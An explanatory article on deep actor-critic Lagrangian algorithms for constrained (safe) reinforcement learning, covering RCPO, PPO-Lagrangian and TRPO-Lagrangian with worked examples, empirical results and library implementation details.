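# Deep actor-critic Lagrangian algorithms in safe reinforcement learning and their empirical record

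## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent, often a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. OpenAI's introductory text *Part 1* defines the agent's goal as maximizing the sum of its rewards, called the return. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

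Safe reinforcement learning, also called constrained reinforcement learning, gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step. The task is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. Lagrangian algorithms dominate among methods that work without a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). They add a cost penalty to the training objective and adjust its weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, during training. The weight rises when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, for example, combine this method with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and SAC.

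### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take from work by Altman in 1999. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit d. J_R(π) stands for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is:

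maximize J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. With several costs there are several conditions, and each gets its own multiplier.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, around this model. In one, a small robot drives to a series of goals across a floor with hazardous patches. By default, the cost is 1 at any step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit in their experiments is d = 25, so a feasible policy averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. They also report the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A run that met the limit on average over all its episodes would have a cost rate of 0.025 or less.

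The cost limit d should be on the same scale as the cost estimate it is compared with. Theoretical work usually discounts future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is often 0.99. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step has a cost return of 25 over 1,000 steps but a discounted cost of about 2.5. An algorithm that compares a discounted estimate with an undiscounted limit of 25 therefore uses a limit about ten times too loose.

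### Why a fixed penalty weight is hard to choose

Ray and colleagues object to replacing the cost limit with a fixed penalty, where the agent trains on reward minus a constant weight times cost, because no formula turns a safety requirement into the right weight before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a weight can produce a safe final policy without ensuring safety during training.

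The right weight seems to vary a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return. That weight was 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 when a simulated car drove to goals, and 30 when a simpler point robot did the same.

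Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a finer sweep, training PPO, a common algorithm described below, with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, ten runs each. The best weight depended on both the task and the cost limit. They then trained at the weight the sweep indicated for each of two limits per task, sixteen cases in all. Average cost still ended above the limit in seven cases, once by 106 at a limit of 400. The ordinary adaptive multiplier exceeded the limit in four cases, always by less than 3. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the fixed weight's misses to smoothing in their estimate of the best weight, so the comparison is a little unfair to the fixed weight. Even so, someone choosing a weight by hand will rarely have a 25-point sweep to work from.

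Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a stronger claim about deep learning in general, that sometimes no fixed penalty weight works. Their example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a penalty weight below 1, the penalized objective has its minimum at π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the original objective its worst possible value.

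The same jump can occur in reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot has a short route that earns 10 at a cost of 50 and a long route that earns 5 at no cost, with a cost limit of d = 25. The best feasible policy takes each route half the time, for a return of 7.5 and a cost of 25. Under a fixed weight λ, the short route scores 10 − 50λ and the long route scores 5. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below 0.1 and always takes the long one when λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so maximizing the score does not favor the half-and-half policy.

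### The Lagrangian objective

The Lagrangian method makes the weight a variable of the problem:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The inner minimum over λ enforces the constraint. If the cost of π exceeds d, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers the expression without bound. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative, and the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only J_R(π). The inner minimum is therefore minus infinity for infeasible policies and the return for feasible ones, so the outer maximum selects the best feasible policy.

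In practice, algorithms alternate small steps on π and λ instead of solving the inner problem for each policy. The justification for this depends on whether the order of max and min matters. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the order does not matter if some policy keeps its cost strictly under the limit. In the two-route example, minimizing over λ after the robot has chosen its best route gives 7.5 at λ = 0.1, the same value as the half-and-half policy. The result covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them.

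Training can still fail to settle on the right policy when the two values are equal. In the two-route example, λ repeatedly rises above 0.1 while the robot takes the short route, then falls below it while the robot takes the long one. Cost averages 25 over the whole process, but the robot never learns the half-and-half policy at any single point. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that such methods generally need to average their iterates to converge. Practitioners of deep reinforcement learning mostly skip the averaging and keep the last network.

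### Actors, critics and the training loop

An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward the current policy will collect from a given state, or from a given state and action. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. Constrained versions add a cost critic, which estimates future cost in the same way, so a positive cost advantage means that the action incurs more cost than average.

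The actor then improves a combined advantage, A_R − λ A_C. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with λ = 4, in which a drone serves a wireless network. Flying to a busy spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, which combine to −0.4. Hovering has advantages of 2.8 and 0.2, which combine to 2.0. The actor therefore learns to avoid flying there at high power, even though that action has the higher reward advantage.

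A Lagrangian actor-critic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Update the reward critic and the cost critic on the recorded data.
3. Update the actor toward more reward and less cost, with λ as the weight on cost.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĵ_C − d)), where Ĵ_C is the current estimate of the policy's cost and η is a step size.

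Some algorithms have no separate cost critic and instead subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Convergence proofs also require λ to change more slowly than the networks.

Take d = 25, a step size of 0.01, and λ = 0 at the start. Three rounds of training with costs of 60, 45 and 20 give:

| Round | Observed cost | Cost minus d | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
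| 2 | 45 | +20 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

In round 2 the policy has improved, but λ still rises because the cost is over the limit. In round 3 the policy is feasible, yet λ barely moves. At this rate it would take ten more rounds at a cost of 20 to bring λ back to zero. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. When λ is 0.50, one more unit of cost is worthwhile only if it brings in at least half a unit of reward.

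This lag is the method's best-known weakness. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain update is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated error rather than the present one. The accumulated error still affects λ after the violation has ended, so cost overshoots the limit and oscillates around it. They add terms for the violation's current size and its trend. With either update, the step size is a compromise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns of violations during learning if λ is not large enough and of slow learning if it starts too large. A large λ can also destabilize the actor because most actor-critic methods are sensitive to large swings in the values they maximize, as *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) observes.

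### The five base algorithms

The loop does not specify how the actor and critics learn. *SGPC* (2026) treats SAC-Lagrangian, TD3-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian as the same method applied to different base algorithms, which can be on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms learn only from data the current policy has just produced, then discard it. Off-policy algorithms also learn from a replay buffer, a store of experience from earlier policies, so they need fewer steps in the environment. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, off-policy learning is more sample-efficient but its value estimates are biased.

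Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is an on-policy algorithm. Each update looks for the largest estimated improvement among policies close to the current one, as measured by how much the action probabilities change. TRPO restricts the change because estimates based on data from the current policy are unreliable for a very different one. Enforcing this restriction takes fairly heavy computation.

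Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the same aim but needs less computation, and it is also on-policy. It divides the new probability of each action by the old one and clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, so moving the ratio further doesn't improve the objective. Ordinary gradient steps are therefore enough. Spoor and colleagues call PPO the most widely used base for Lagrangian methods.

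Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an off-policy algorithm. Its actor outputs one action for each state, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actions.

TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) reduces DDPG's tendency to overestimate reward. It trains two reward critics and uses the smaller estimate, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds noise to the actions used to compute the critics' training targets.

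Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy and, like TD3, takes the smaller of two reward estimates. But its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. The weight on the bonus is usually adjusted during training by the same kind of multiplier update that constrained algorithms apply to cost.

On-policy versions usually estimate Ĵ_C by averaging the cost of recent episodes. Off-policy versions often estimate it with the cost critic, as *SGPC* does, so any error in that critic affects λ.

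### What the method guarantees

The Lagrangian method guarantees only that the final policy's expected cost is at or under d if training converges, and this depends on good estimates and enough training. The four overshoots that Spoor and colleagues found with the adaptive multiplier were small, but they were averages over finished runs.

Lagrangian methods do not guarantee that the constraints hold during training. When λ starts at zero, the first policies face no penalty, and λ grows only in response to violations. Ray and colleagues state that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself describe how to explore safely. They also note that standard algorithms without a replay buffer or a model must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Unsafe events during training matter little for a simulated robot.

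A limit on average cost also does not bound the cost of any single episode. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that a simulated car driving to goals under TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 16.65 during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more and one in a hundred had a cost of 64 or more. Cost also varies between training runs. In a button-pressing task with a limit of d = 25, Spoor and colleagues measured a mean cost of 24.85 over ten runs of a PID-style multiplier, with a standard deviation of 8.39, so some of the ten policies exceeded the limit even though their average did not.

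Where even a single violation is unacceptable, Bista recommends a separate safeguard, such as a filter that checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

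## Reward-constrained policy optimization: the penalty folded into the reward

A Lagrangian actor-critic method can work without a cost critic. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains an otherwise ordinary actor-critic algorithm on the result, r − λc. Its single critic learns the value of this penalized reward.

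Tessler and colleagues chose this design to limit quantities that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic trains on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A discounted sum of costs obeys this equation, but other quantities may not. For example, each step's share of an episode's average motor torque depends on how many steps the episode will last.

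RCPO therefore uses the cost in two forms. The actor and critic train on the discounted sum, which Tessler and colleagues call a guiding penalty. RCPO updates the multiplier using the quantity the designer wants to limit, measured over whole episodes.

### The algorithm step by step

1. The actor takes an action in state s, and the environment returns a reward r, a cost c and the next state s′.
2. The algorithm computes a target, r − λc + γV(s′), where V is the critic's current estimate and γ the discount factor.
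3. The critic moves its estimate V(s) toward the target.
4. The actor makes the action more likely if the target is above V(s) and less likely if it is below.
5. When the episode ends, the usual multiplier update changes λ, with the constrained quantity as measured in that episode as the cost estimate.

Suppose r = 1, c = 0.4, λ = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 20. The critic's target is r − λc + γV(s′) = 1 − 0.2 + 19.8 = 20.6. If V(s) is 20, the action did better than expected, so the policy update makes it more likely.

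Step 5 uses a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over sampled episodes that doesn't rely on a learned critic. A biased critic can distort the actor's updates, but it cannot make λ respond to a cost that did not occur. However, the estimate is noisy and available only when an episode ends.

### Three learning rates

The convergence proof requires the critic to learn fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest. It also requires all the step sizes to shrink over time and the ratio of λ's step size to the actor's to go to zero.

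The order lets the proof treat the three processes one at a time. The policy and λ barely change while the critic learns, so the critic converges to the value of the current policy at the current λ. The actor then learns with a correct critic and a nearly constant λ. By the time λ changes noticeably, the actor has finished adapting to the previous λ, so the measured cost reflects the effect of that λ.

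A mixed critic makes this order more important because the value it learns depends on λ. For a given policy, the critic converges to V_R − λV_C, where V_R is the discounted value of the reward and V_C that of the cost. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 0.4 at every step. With γ = 0.99, V_R is 100 and V_C is 40, so the mixed value at λ = 0.5 is 80. If λ jumps to 1, the correct value becomes 60, but the critic's next target is 1 − 0.4 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.8. Even if the critic matched each new target exactly, the gap would shrink by only 1% per round, and half of it would remain after 69 rounds. Targets that sum many sampled steps before using the critic's estimate close the gap faster.

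Until the critic catches up with a change in λ, the one-step target weights the immediate cost by the new λ but all later costs by the old one. When λ rises, an action that incurs no immediate cost but leads into a hazard ten steps later is therefore penalized too little. The measured cost stays high, λ keeps rising, and by the time the critic catches up, the penalty may be much larger than the task needs. When λ falls, later costs are instead penalized too much.

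Tessler and colleagues did not keep to the full order. On the simulated robots, their actor's learning rate was 0.0003, twice the critic's 0.00015. They did give λ a very low rate, 0.0000005, and applied a decay to avoid oscillations. But the decay factor is so close to one that a million applications would lower the rate by only 0.1%, so it hardly meets the requirement of shrinking steps. Learning rates are only a rough guide to actual speed, because they multiply gradients of different sizes.

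One reproduction broke the order of learning rates more openly. *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with the machine learning conference ICLR, added RCPO to a standard PPO implementation and trained a two-legged running robot, HalfCheetah, for a million steps. λ had too little effect at the original settings, so the bloggers raised its learning rate above the policy's. They also gave the actor and critic the same rate. They report results comparable to the original, which is some evidence, though from only one task, that the order is not strictly necessary in practice. However, the update code in the post subtracts a variable named for λ where the formula beside it subtracts the limit. This may be only a slip in naming, but if not, λ tracked the measured cost regardless of the limit.

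The reproduction also bears on Tessler and colleagues' claim that RCPO is invariant to reward scale. The final solution may be invariant, but the time needed to reach it is not. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect, and reaching that value from zero at the same learning rate takes roughly ten times as long.

### What the convergence proof assumes

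Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the constraint. The proof assumes the three learning rates just described, bounded values, bounded noise and parameters that do not diverge. Its most demanding assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted cost, which is the guiding penalty, meets the constraint. A local minimum here is a policy whose discounted cost no small change can reduce.

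While the constraint is violated, λ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the reward. The actor then only reduces the discounted cost, and it stops at a local minimum of that cost. If every local minimum is feasible, λ stops growing and the algorithm has found an acceptable policy. Otherwise, the actor can get stuck at an infeasible one however large λ becomes.

The paper's example is a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque minimizes both the discounted cost and the average torque, and it satisfies the limit. If gradient descent can reach this policy from any starting point, the guarantee holds.

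The discounted penalty can favor a policy that violates the constraint. Suppose a robot must choose between a route with a cost of 1 at the first step and a route with a cost of 1 at each of 100 steps, starting at step 500. The limit on total cost is 25, so only the first route is feasible. With γ = 0.99, however, the first route has a discounted cost of 1, while the second has a total cost of 100 but a discounted cost of only about 0.42 because its costs come so late. Raising λ therefore pushes the robot toward the infeasible route, the violation continues, and λ rises again.

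When the assumption does not hold, Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient of the original constraint from sampled episodes instead, without the critic, which increases variance. They add that if the original constraint also has infeasible local minima, the penalty acts only as a regularizer, pushing the policy toward lower cost without guaranteeing that it meets the limit.

Even when every assumption holds, the proof guarantees feasibility but not performance, so the robot that applies no torque is an acceptable end point. Tessler and colleagues say that stricter assumptions such as convexity might ensure the best solution, but that these do not hold in practice. The assumption about local minima is also hard to check for a neural network.

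### The Mars rover grid

The first experiment tests whether the critic helps. A rover crosses a grid from the top left corner to the top right. Shorter paths pass more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The rover loses 0.01 reward for each step it takes, and with probability 0.05 it moves in a random direction. The constraint limits the probability of crashing to either 1% or 50%.

Tessler and colleagues trained RCPO with A2C, a simple on-policy actor-critic algorithm, and compared it with a Lagrangian method that estimates the penalty from whole sampled episodes. RCPO converged faster and varied less at both limits. They show this in learning curves but don't give numbers for the size of the gain.

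The task suits the guiding penalty rather well because episodes on a small grid are short. Discounting therefore changes the weight of a crash only slightly, and a policy that lowers the discounted penalty will nearly always lower the crash probability too. The comparison shows the benefit of a critic when its signal is close to the true constraint.

### Six robots with a torque limit

The second experiment used six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The average torque had to stay under 25% to prolong the life of the motors. Tessler and colleagues ran PPO with an adaptive λ for a million steps and compared it with PPO under fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives final torque and reward, with the best result among the nonzero fixed penalties that met the limit in the middle column.

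| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | λ = 100: 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | λ = 0.1: 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | λ = 0.1: 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | none | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | λ = 0.1: 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
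| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | λ = 0.1: 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

RCPO met the limit on Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant and ended slightly above it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues call all six results feasible or near feasible, which is fair if a small overshoot is acceptable.

No single fixed penalty suited every task, as in the weight sweeps described earlier. A weight of 0.1 stopped HalfCheetah from running but left Swimmer at 32.8% torque and Humanoid at 28.5%. RCPO used the same settings on all six robots and never exceeded the limit by much.

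On Walker2d, however, a fixed penalty of 0.1 beat RCPO on both measures, and Tessler and colleagues concede that RCPO did not win there. The run with no penalty ended just under the limit with more than five times RCPO's reward. Since plain PPO satisfied the constraint by itself, adding the constraint should not have reduced the reward, so λ probably rose earlier in training and held the robot back. On Ant, RCPO ended ten points under the limit and barely ahead of the fixed penalty. The runs with λ = 0.1, λ = 100 and RCPO all reached a reward of around 1,000 at 15% to 17% torque, which suggests that they learned much the same low-torque behavior.

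Noise limits how much we can conclude from these numbers. A penalty weight of 0.00001 can hardly affect training, but Swimmer's torque was 37.4% with it and 30.4% without, and Hopper's reward was 1768.2 with it and 2610.7 without. If runs that should be nearly identical differ this much, RCPO's overshoots of 0.2 to 1.7 points and its narrow successes on Swimmer and Humanoid mean little. The gap between 823.5 and 591.6 on Walker2d could also be noise.

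The other limitation is the choice of baselines. Tessler and colleagues tested no fixed penalty weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a factor of ten thousand, and a well-chosen weight in that range might have done much better on HalfCheetah. They left out constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that builds a cost limit into TRPO's update, because CPO handles only discounted sums. They also didn't test RCPO's single critic against the obvious alternative, a Lagrangian method with a separate cost critic.

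### One critic or two

With perfect critics and a constant λ, one critic or two would give the actor the same signal, because the value of r − λc is exactly V_R − λV_C. The arguments for either choice all concern training, when the critics are imperfect and λ changes.

RCPO is simple because it has only one value network to train. Any existing actor-critic code can run it once the code subtracts λc from the reward and updates λ, and ICLR Blogposts shows the change to PPO in a few lines.

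Its main disadvantage, as shown above, is that every change in λ makes the critic wrong. Separate critics avoid this because V_R and V_C do not contain λ, so a new λ takes effect at once on both immediate and distant costs. The mixed critic's target can also move a long way. In the example where V_R is 100 and V_C is 40, increasing λ from 0.5 to 10 takes the mixed value from 80 to −300. Separate critics also allow different discount factors for reward and cost, which could reduce the mismatch between the guiding penalty and the real constraint.

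Using separate reward and cost critics adds a second network, whose errors λ multiplies. Two critics still seem the better default when λ has to move quickly, and PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as usually implemented use separate cost advantages. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, gives λ a learning rate of 0.035 and the PPO actor 0.0003. These rates are not directly comparable because λ changes only once per epoch while the actor takes many steps, but the setting is far from RCPO's extremely slow multiplier.

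An early extension of RCPO had already separated the two estimates. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, wanted to limit how far returns fall below a target. This shortfall does not obey the Bellman equation, so they used an upper bound that does, the sum of the shortfalls at each step. If the target is zero and two steps earn −1 and 3, the total has no shortfall, but the bound is 1. Their algorithm learns this bound and the reward value separately and combines them with λ in the actor's update. It also replaces the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a policy update as TRPO does.

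### What later libraries call RCPO

The name RCPO no longer always refers to the 2018 algorithm. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of OmniSafe, another open-source library, lists RCPO as a second-order method, a group that includes TRPO and the natural policy gradient. Tessler and colleagues used A2C and PPO, which are both first-order. OmniSafe's scripts also group RCPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian under the name "naive Lagrange".

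OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, the natural policy gradient, DDPG, SAC and TD3. The benchmark's RCPO is very likely the natural-gradient version, since no other entry could be. It probably also has separate reward and cost critics, like OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian. SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization* also lists RCPO next to PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

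These libraries' implementations seem to keep the original's multiplier update from sampled episode costs, which most on-policy Lagrangian methods share. They probably drop the single mixed critic, and with it the strongest reason for updating λ very slowly. A score for "RCPO" in one of these libraries' benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues analyzed.

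## PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

Like RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian update λ from measured episode costs, but they train separate critics for reward and cost. Ray and colleagues built both in 2019 as baselines for Safety Gym, where they stayed much closer to the cost limit than CPO did. OpenAI released the code as Safety Starter Agents and announced it in its *Safety Gym* post. OmniSafe and SafePO contain their own versions, and small differences between implementations can affect training.

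### One training epoch

An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the networks. In OmniSafe's benchmark, an epoch is 20,000 environment steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a run has 500 epochs. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per epoch for two simple robots and 60,000 for a four-legged one. An epoch of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows:

1. The current policy acts in the environment. The program records every state, action, reward and cost, along with the probability the policy gave to each action.
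2. The two critics estimate the future reward and future cost of each recorded state. From these estimates the program computes a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for every step.
3. The program averages the total cost of the recorded episodes and updates λ.
4. It combines the two advantages into one score per step, using the new λ.
5. The actor trains on these scores for several passes over the data, with a restriction on how far the policy can move.
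6. Both critics train on the rewards and costs that followed each state, and the program discards the data.

TRPO-Lagrangian differs only in step 5.

OmniSafe's code updates λ before the actor, although its tutorial puts the λ update last. If λ is updated last, the actor trains with a weight based on the previous batch. This hardly matters while cost changes slowly, but after a sudden rise the actor takes one more step with the old weight.

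### Computing the two advantages

Most PPO and TRPO implementations use generalized advantage estimation. For cost, the program first computes an error at each step t:

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

Here c_t is the cost of the step and V_C is the cost critic's estimate of future cost. Suppose the critic estimates 3.0 in the current state and 2.6 in the next, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 on the way. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 2.6 − 3.0 = 0.574, so the step was more costly than the critic had estimated.

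The cost advantage is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones:

A_C = δ_t + (γℓ)δ_{t+1} + (γℓ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter ℓ ranges from 0 to 1. At ℓ = 0 the advantage depends on a single step's cost and the critic's estimates. At ℓ = 1 it depends mostly on the costs that actually followed, which reduces bias from the critic but adds noise. Papers usually write this parameter as λ too, though it is unrelated to the multiplier. The program computes A_R in the same way from rewards and the reward critic, and OmniSafe has separate settings of γ and ℓ for cost.

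### The combined advantage

The actor trains on the combined advantage, now divided by 1 + λ:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the actor can choose between two actions in some state. Action A has a reward advantage of 1.0 and a cost advantage of 2.0. Action B has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of −0.5. The scores at several values of λ are:

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Score of A | Score of B |
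|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −1.50 | 0.45 |

The actor favors A at λ = 0.2 and B at λ = 0.5. The switch happens at λ = 0.32, where A's score, 1.0 − 2.0λ, equals B's score, 0.2 + 0.5λ. Above λ = 0.5, A's score is negative, and training makes A less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ shrinks both scores by the same factor, so it keeps them at a reasonable size without changing which action scores higher. Without it, the scores at λ = 5 would be −9.0 and 2.7. Stooke and colleagues introduced the division because a large λ can otherwise change the policy's parameters too much in one update and destabilize learning. They also applied it to the plain Lagrangian baselines in their experiments, and OmniSafe uses the same formula in its PPO-Lagrangian code.

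Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add to 1, so λ only sets the balance between them. Stooke and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could control the cost weight u = λ/(1 + λ) directly, since u lies between 0 and 1, but they did not test this.

### The PPO step and the TRPO step

PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO's clipping to these scores. At λ = 1, with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, action B's own term stops raising its probability at 1.2 times the old value, and action A's own term stops lowering its probability at 0.8 times. OmniSafe combines the reward and cost advantages before clipping, while Stooke and colleagues use separate clipped objectives for reward and cost.

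Clipping restricts the policy only loosely because all actions share one network. Updates for some states also change the probabilities in others, so ratios can drift well outside the clipping range. Many versions of PPO therefore also stop training early in an epoch if the policy has moved too far.

TRPO restricts the size of the step explicitly. Let g be the gradient of the combined objective with respect to the policy's parameters, and let H be the matrix that describes how fast the action probabilities change as the parameters move. The program looks for the parameter change x that maximizes gᵀx while ½xᵀHx stays at or below a small number δ. The solution is:

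x = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

TRPO-Lagrangian approximates H⁻¹g with an iterative method, then shortens the step if necessary until the estimated objective improves and the new policy is within the allowed distance of the previous policy.

This formula implies that dividing by 1 + λ should make no difference to TRPO-Lagrangian. If g becomes ten times larger, H⁻¹g also becomes ten times larger, but the square root becomes ten times smaller, so x stays the same. PPO does not have this exact invariance. Its actor usually trains with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant large λ would do less harm than one might expect. But Adam's record of past gradients adjusts slowly, so a sudden jump in λ can still produce large steps temporarily.

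Neither the PPO update nor the TRPO update checks whether the new policy meets the cost limit. CPO tries to meet the limit at each update by computing a new penalty from scratch, while the Lagrangian versions rely on λ to correct the policy over many epochs. Limiting how far the policy can move in each update slows this correction. If the policy takes ten epochs to reach the limit, λ keeps rising throughout and may end up larger than the task needs.

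### Implementation choices

The multiplier λ must stay at or above zero. OmniSafe (2023) stores λ as a trainable number and resets it to zero whenever an update makes it negative. A common alternative stores an unrestricted number x and uses λ = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. However, x can drift far below zero while the policy is feasible. At x = −5, λ is only 0.007, and x has to rise most of the way back to zero before the penalty has much effect again.

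The textbook update changes λ in proportion to the violation. OmniSafe lets the user choose any PyTorch optimizer for λ, and SafePO uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, and the gradient here is the violation. If the policy exceeds the limit by the same amount every epoch, λ therefore rises by about 0.035 per epoch, whether that amount is 5 or 500.

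Adam also has momentum, so each step depends on past violations. Suppose cost is 35 above the limit for ten epochs and then stays 5 below it. With plain updates, λ starts to fall at once. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, it keeps rising for another 16 epochs, by less each time. Momentum can also delay a rise in λ. If cost has been 20 below the limit for a long time, with λ at zero, and then jumps to 10 above it, λ stays at zero for ten more epochs.

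Adam smooths the updates, as SafePO's documentation states, but the smoothing adds to the lag that already causes overshoot.

**The initial value.** SafePO starts λ at 0.001, so the first policies train almost without a penalty. If λ rises by 0.035 per epoch, it takes ten epochs to pass 0.32, where the actor in the earlier example switches to the safer action. At 20,000 steps per epoch, the actor prefers the riskier action for 200,000 steps. OmniSafe's tutorial says users often struggle to find a compromise for both the initial value and the learning rate.

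OmniSafe can cap λ but doesn't by default. Without a cap, λ can grow very large while the policy is still learning to meet the limit. For example, with plain updates and a step size of 0.01, a cost 35 above the limit for 100 epochs raises λ to 35, which reduces the weight on reward to less than 3%. If cost then settles 5 below the limit, λ falls by 0.05 per epoch and takes 700 epochs to return to zero, longer than a whole OmniSafe benchmark run.

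Capping the multiplier at 2 would cut those 700 epochs to 40. But if a task needs a multiplier of 3 to stay within the limit, a policy trained with that cap will keep violating it however long it trains.

PPO implementations often standardize advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OmniSafe has separate switches for reward and cost advantages.

If the reward and cost advantages are both standardized, the effective weight on cost relative to reward is no longer λ but λσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. Suppose λ = 0.5 and σ_R = 2. If σ_C is 1, the effective weight is 1. If the policy learns to avoid most hazards and σ_C drops to 0.1, the effective weight rises to 10, even though λ hasn't changed and the policy is now safer. The actor may then respond largely to noise in the cost critic. One fix is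 to subtract the mean from the cost advantages without rescaling them.

Rescaling does help, though, because it lets one learning rate for λ work for tasks with very different reward scales. Stooke and colleagues propose a more direct method, which multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. They tested it on PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to goals, with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The three learning curves were nearly identical with the method but differed dramatically without it.

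**Early stopping.** Ray and colleagues report that OpenAI's version of PPO stops updating the actor early instead of using the other safeguards common in PPO code. According to SourcePulse's short summary of the repository, *safety-starter-agents*, the code omits observation normalization, reward normalization and clipping of the critic's loss. OmniSafe offers early stopping as an option, along with an entropy bonus and a limit on gradient size.

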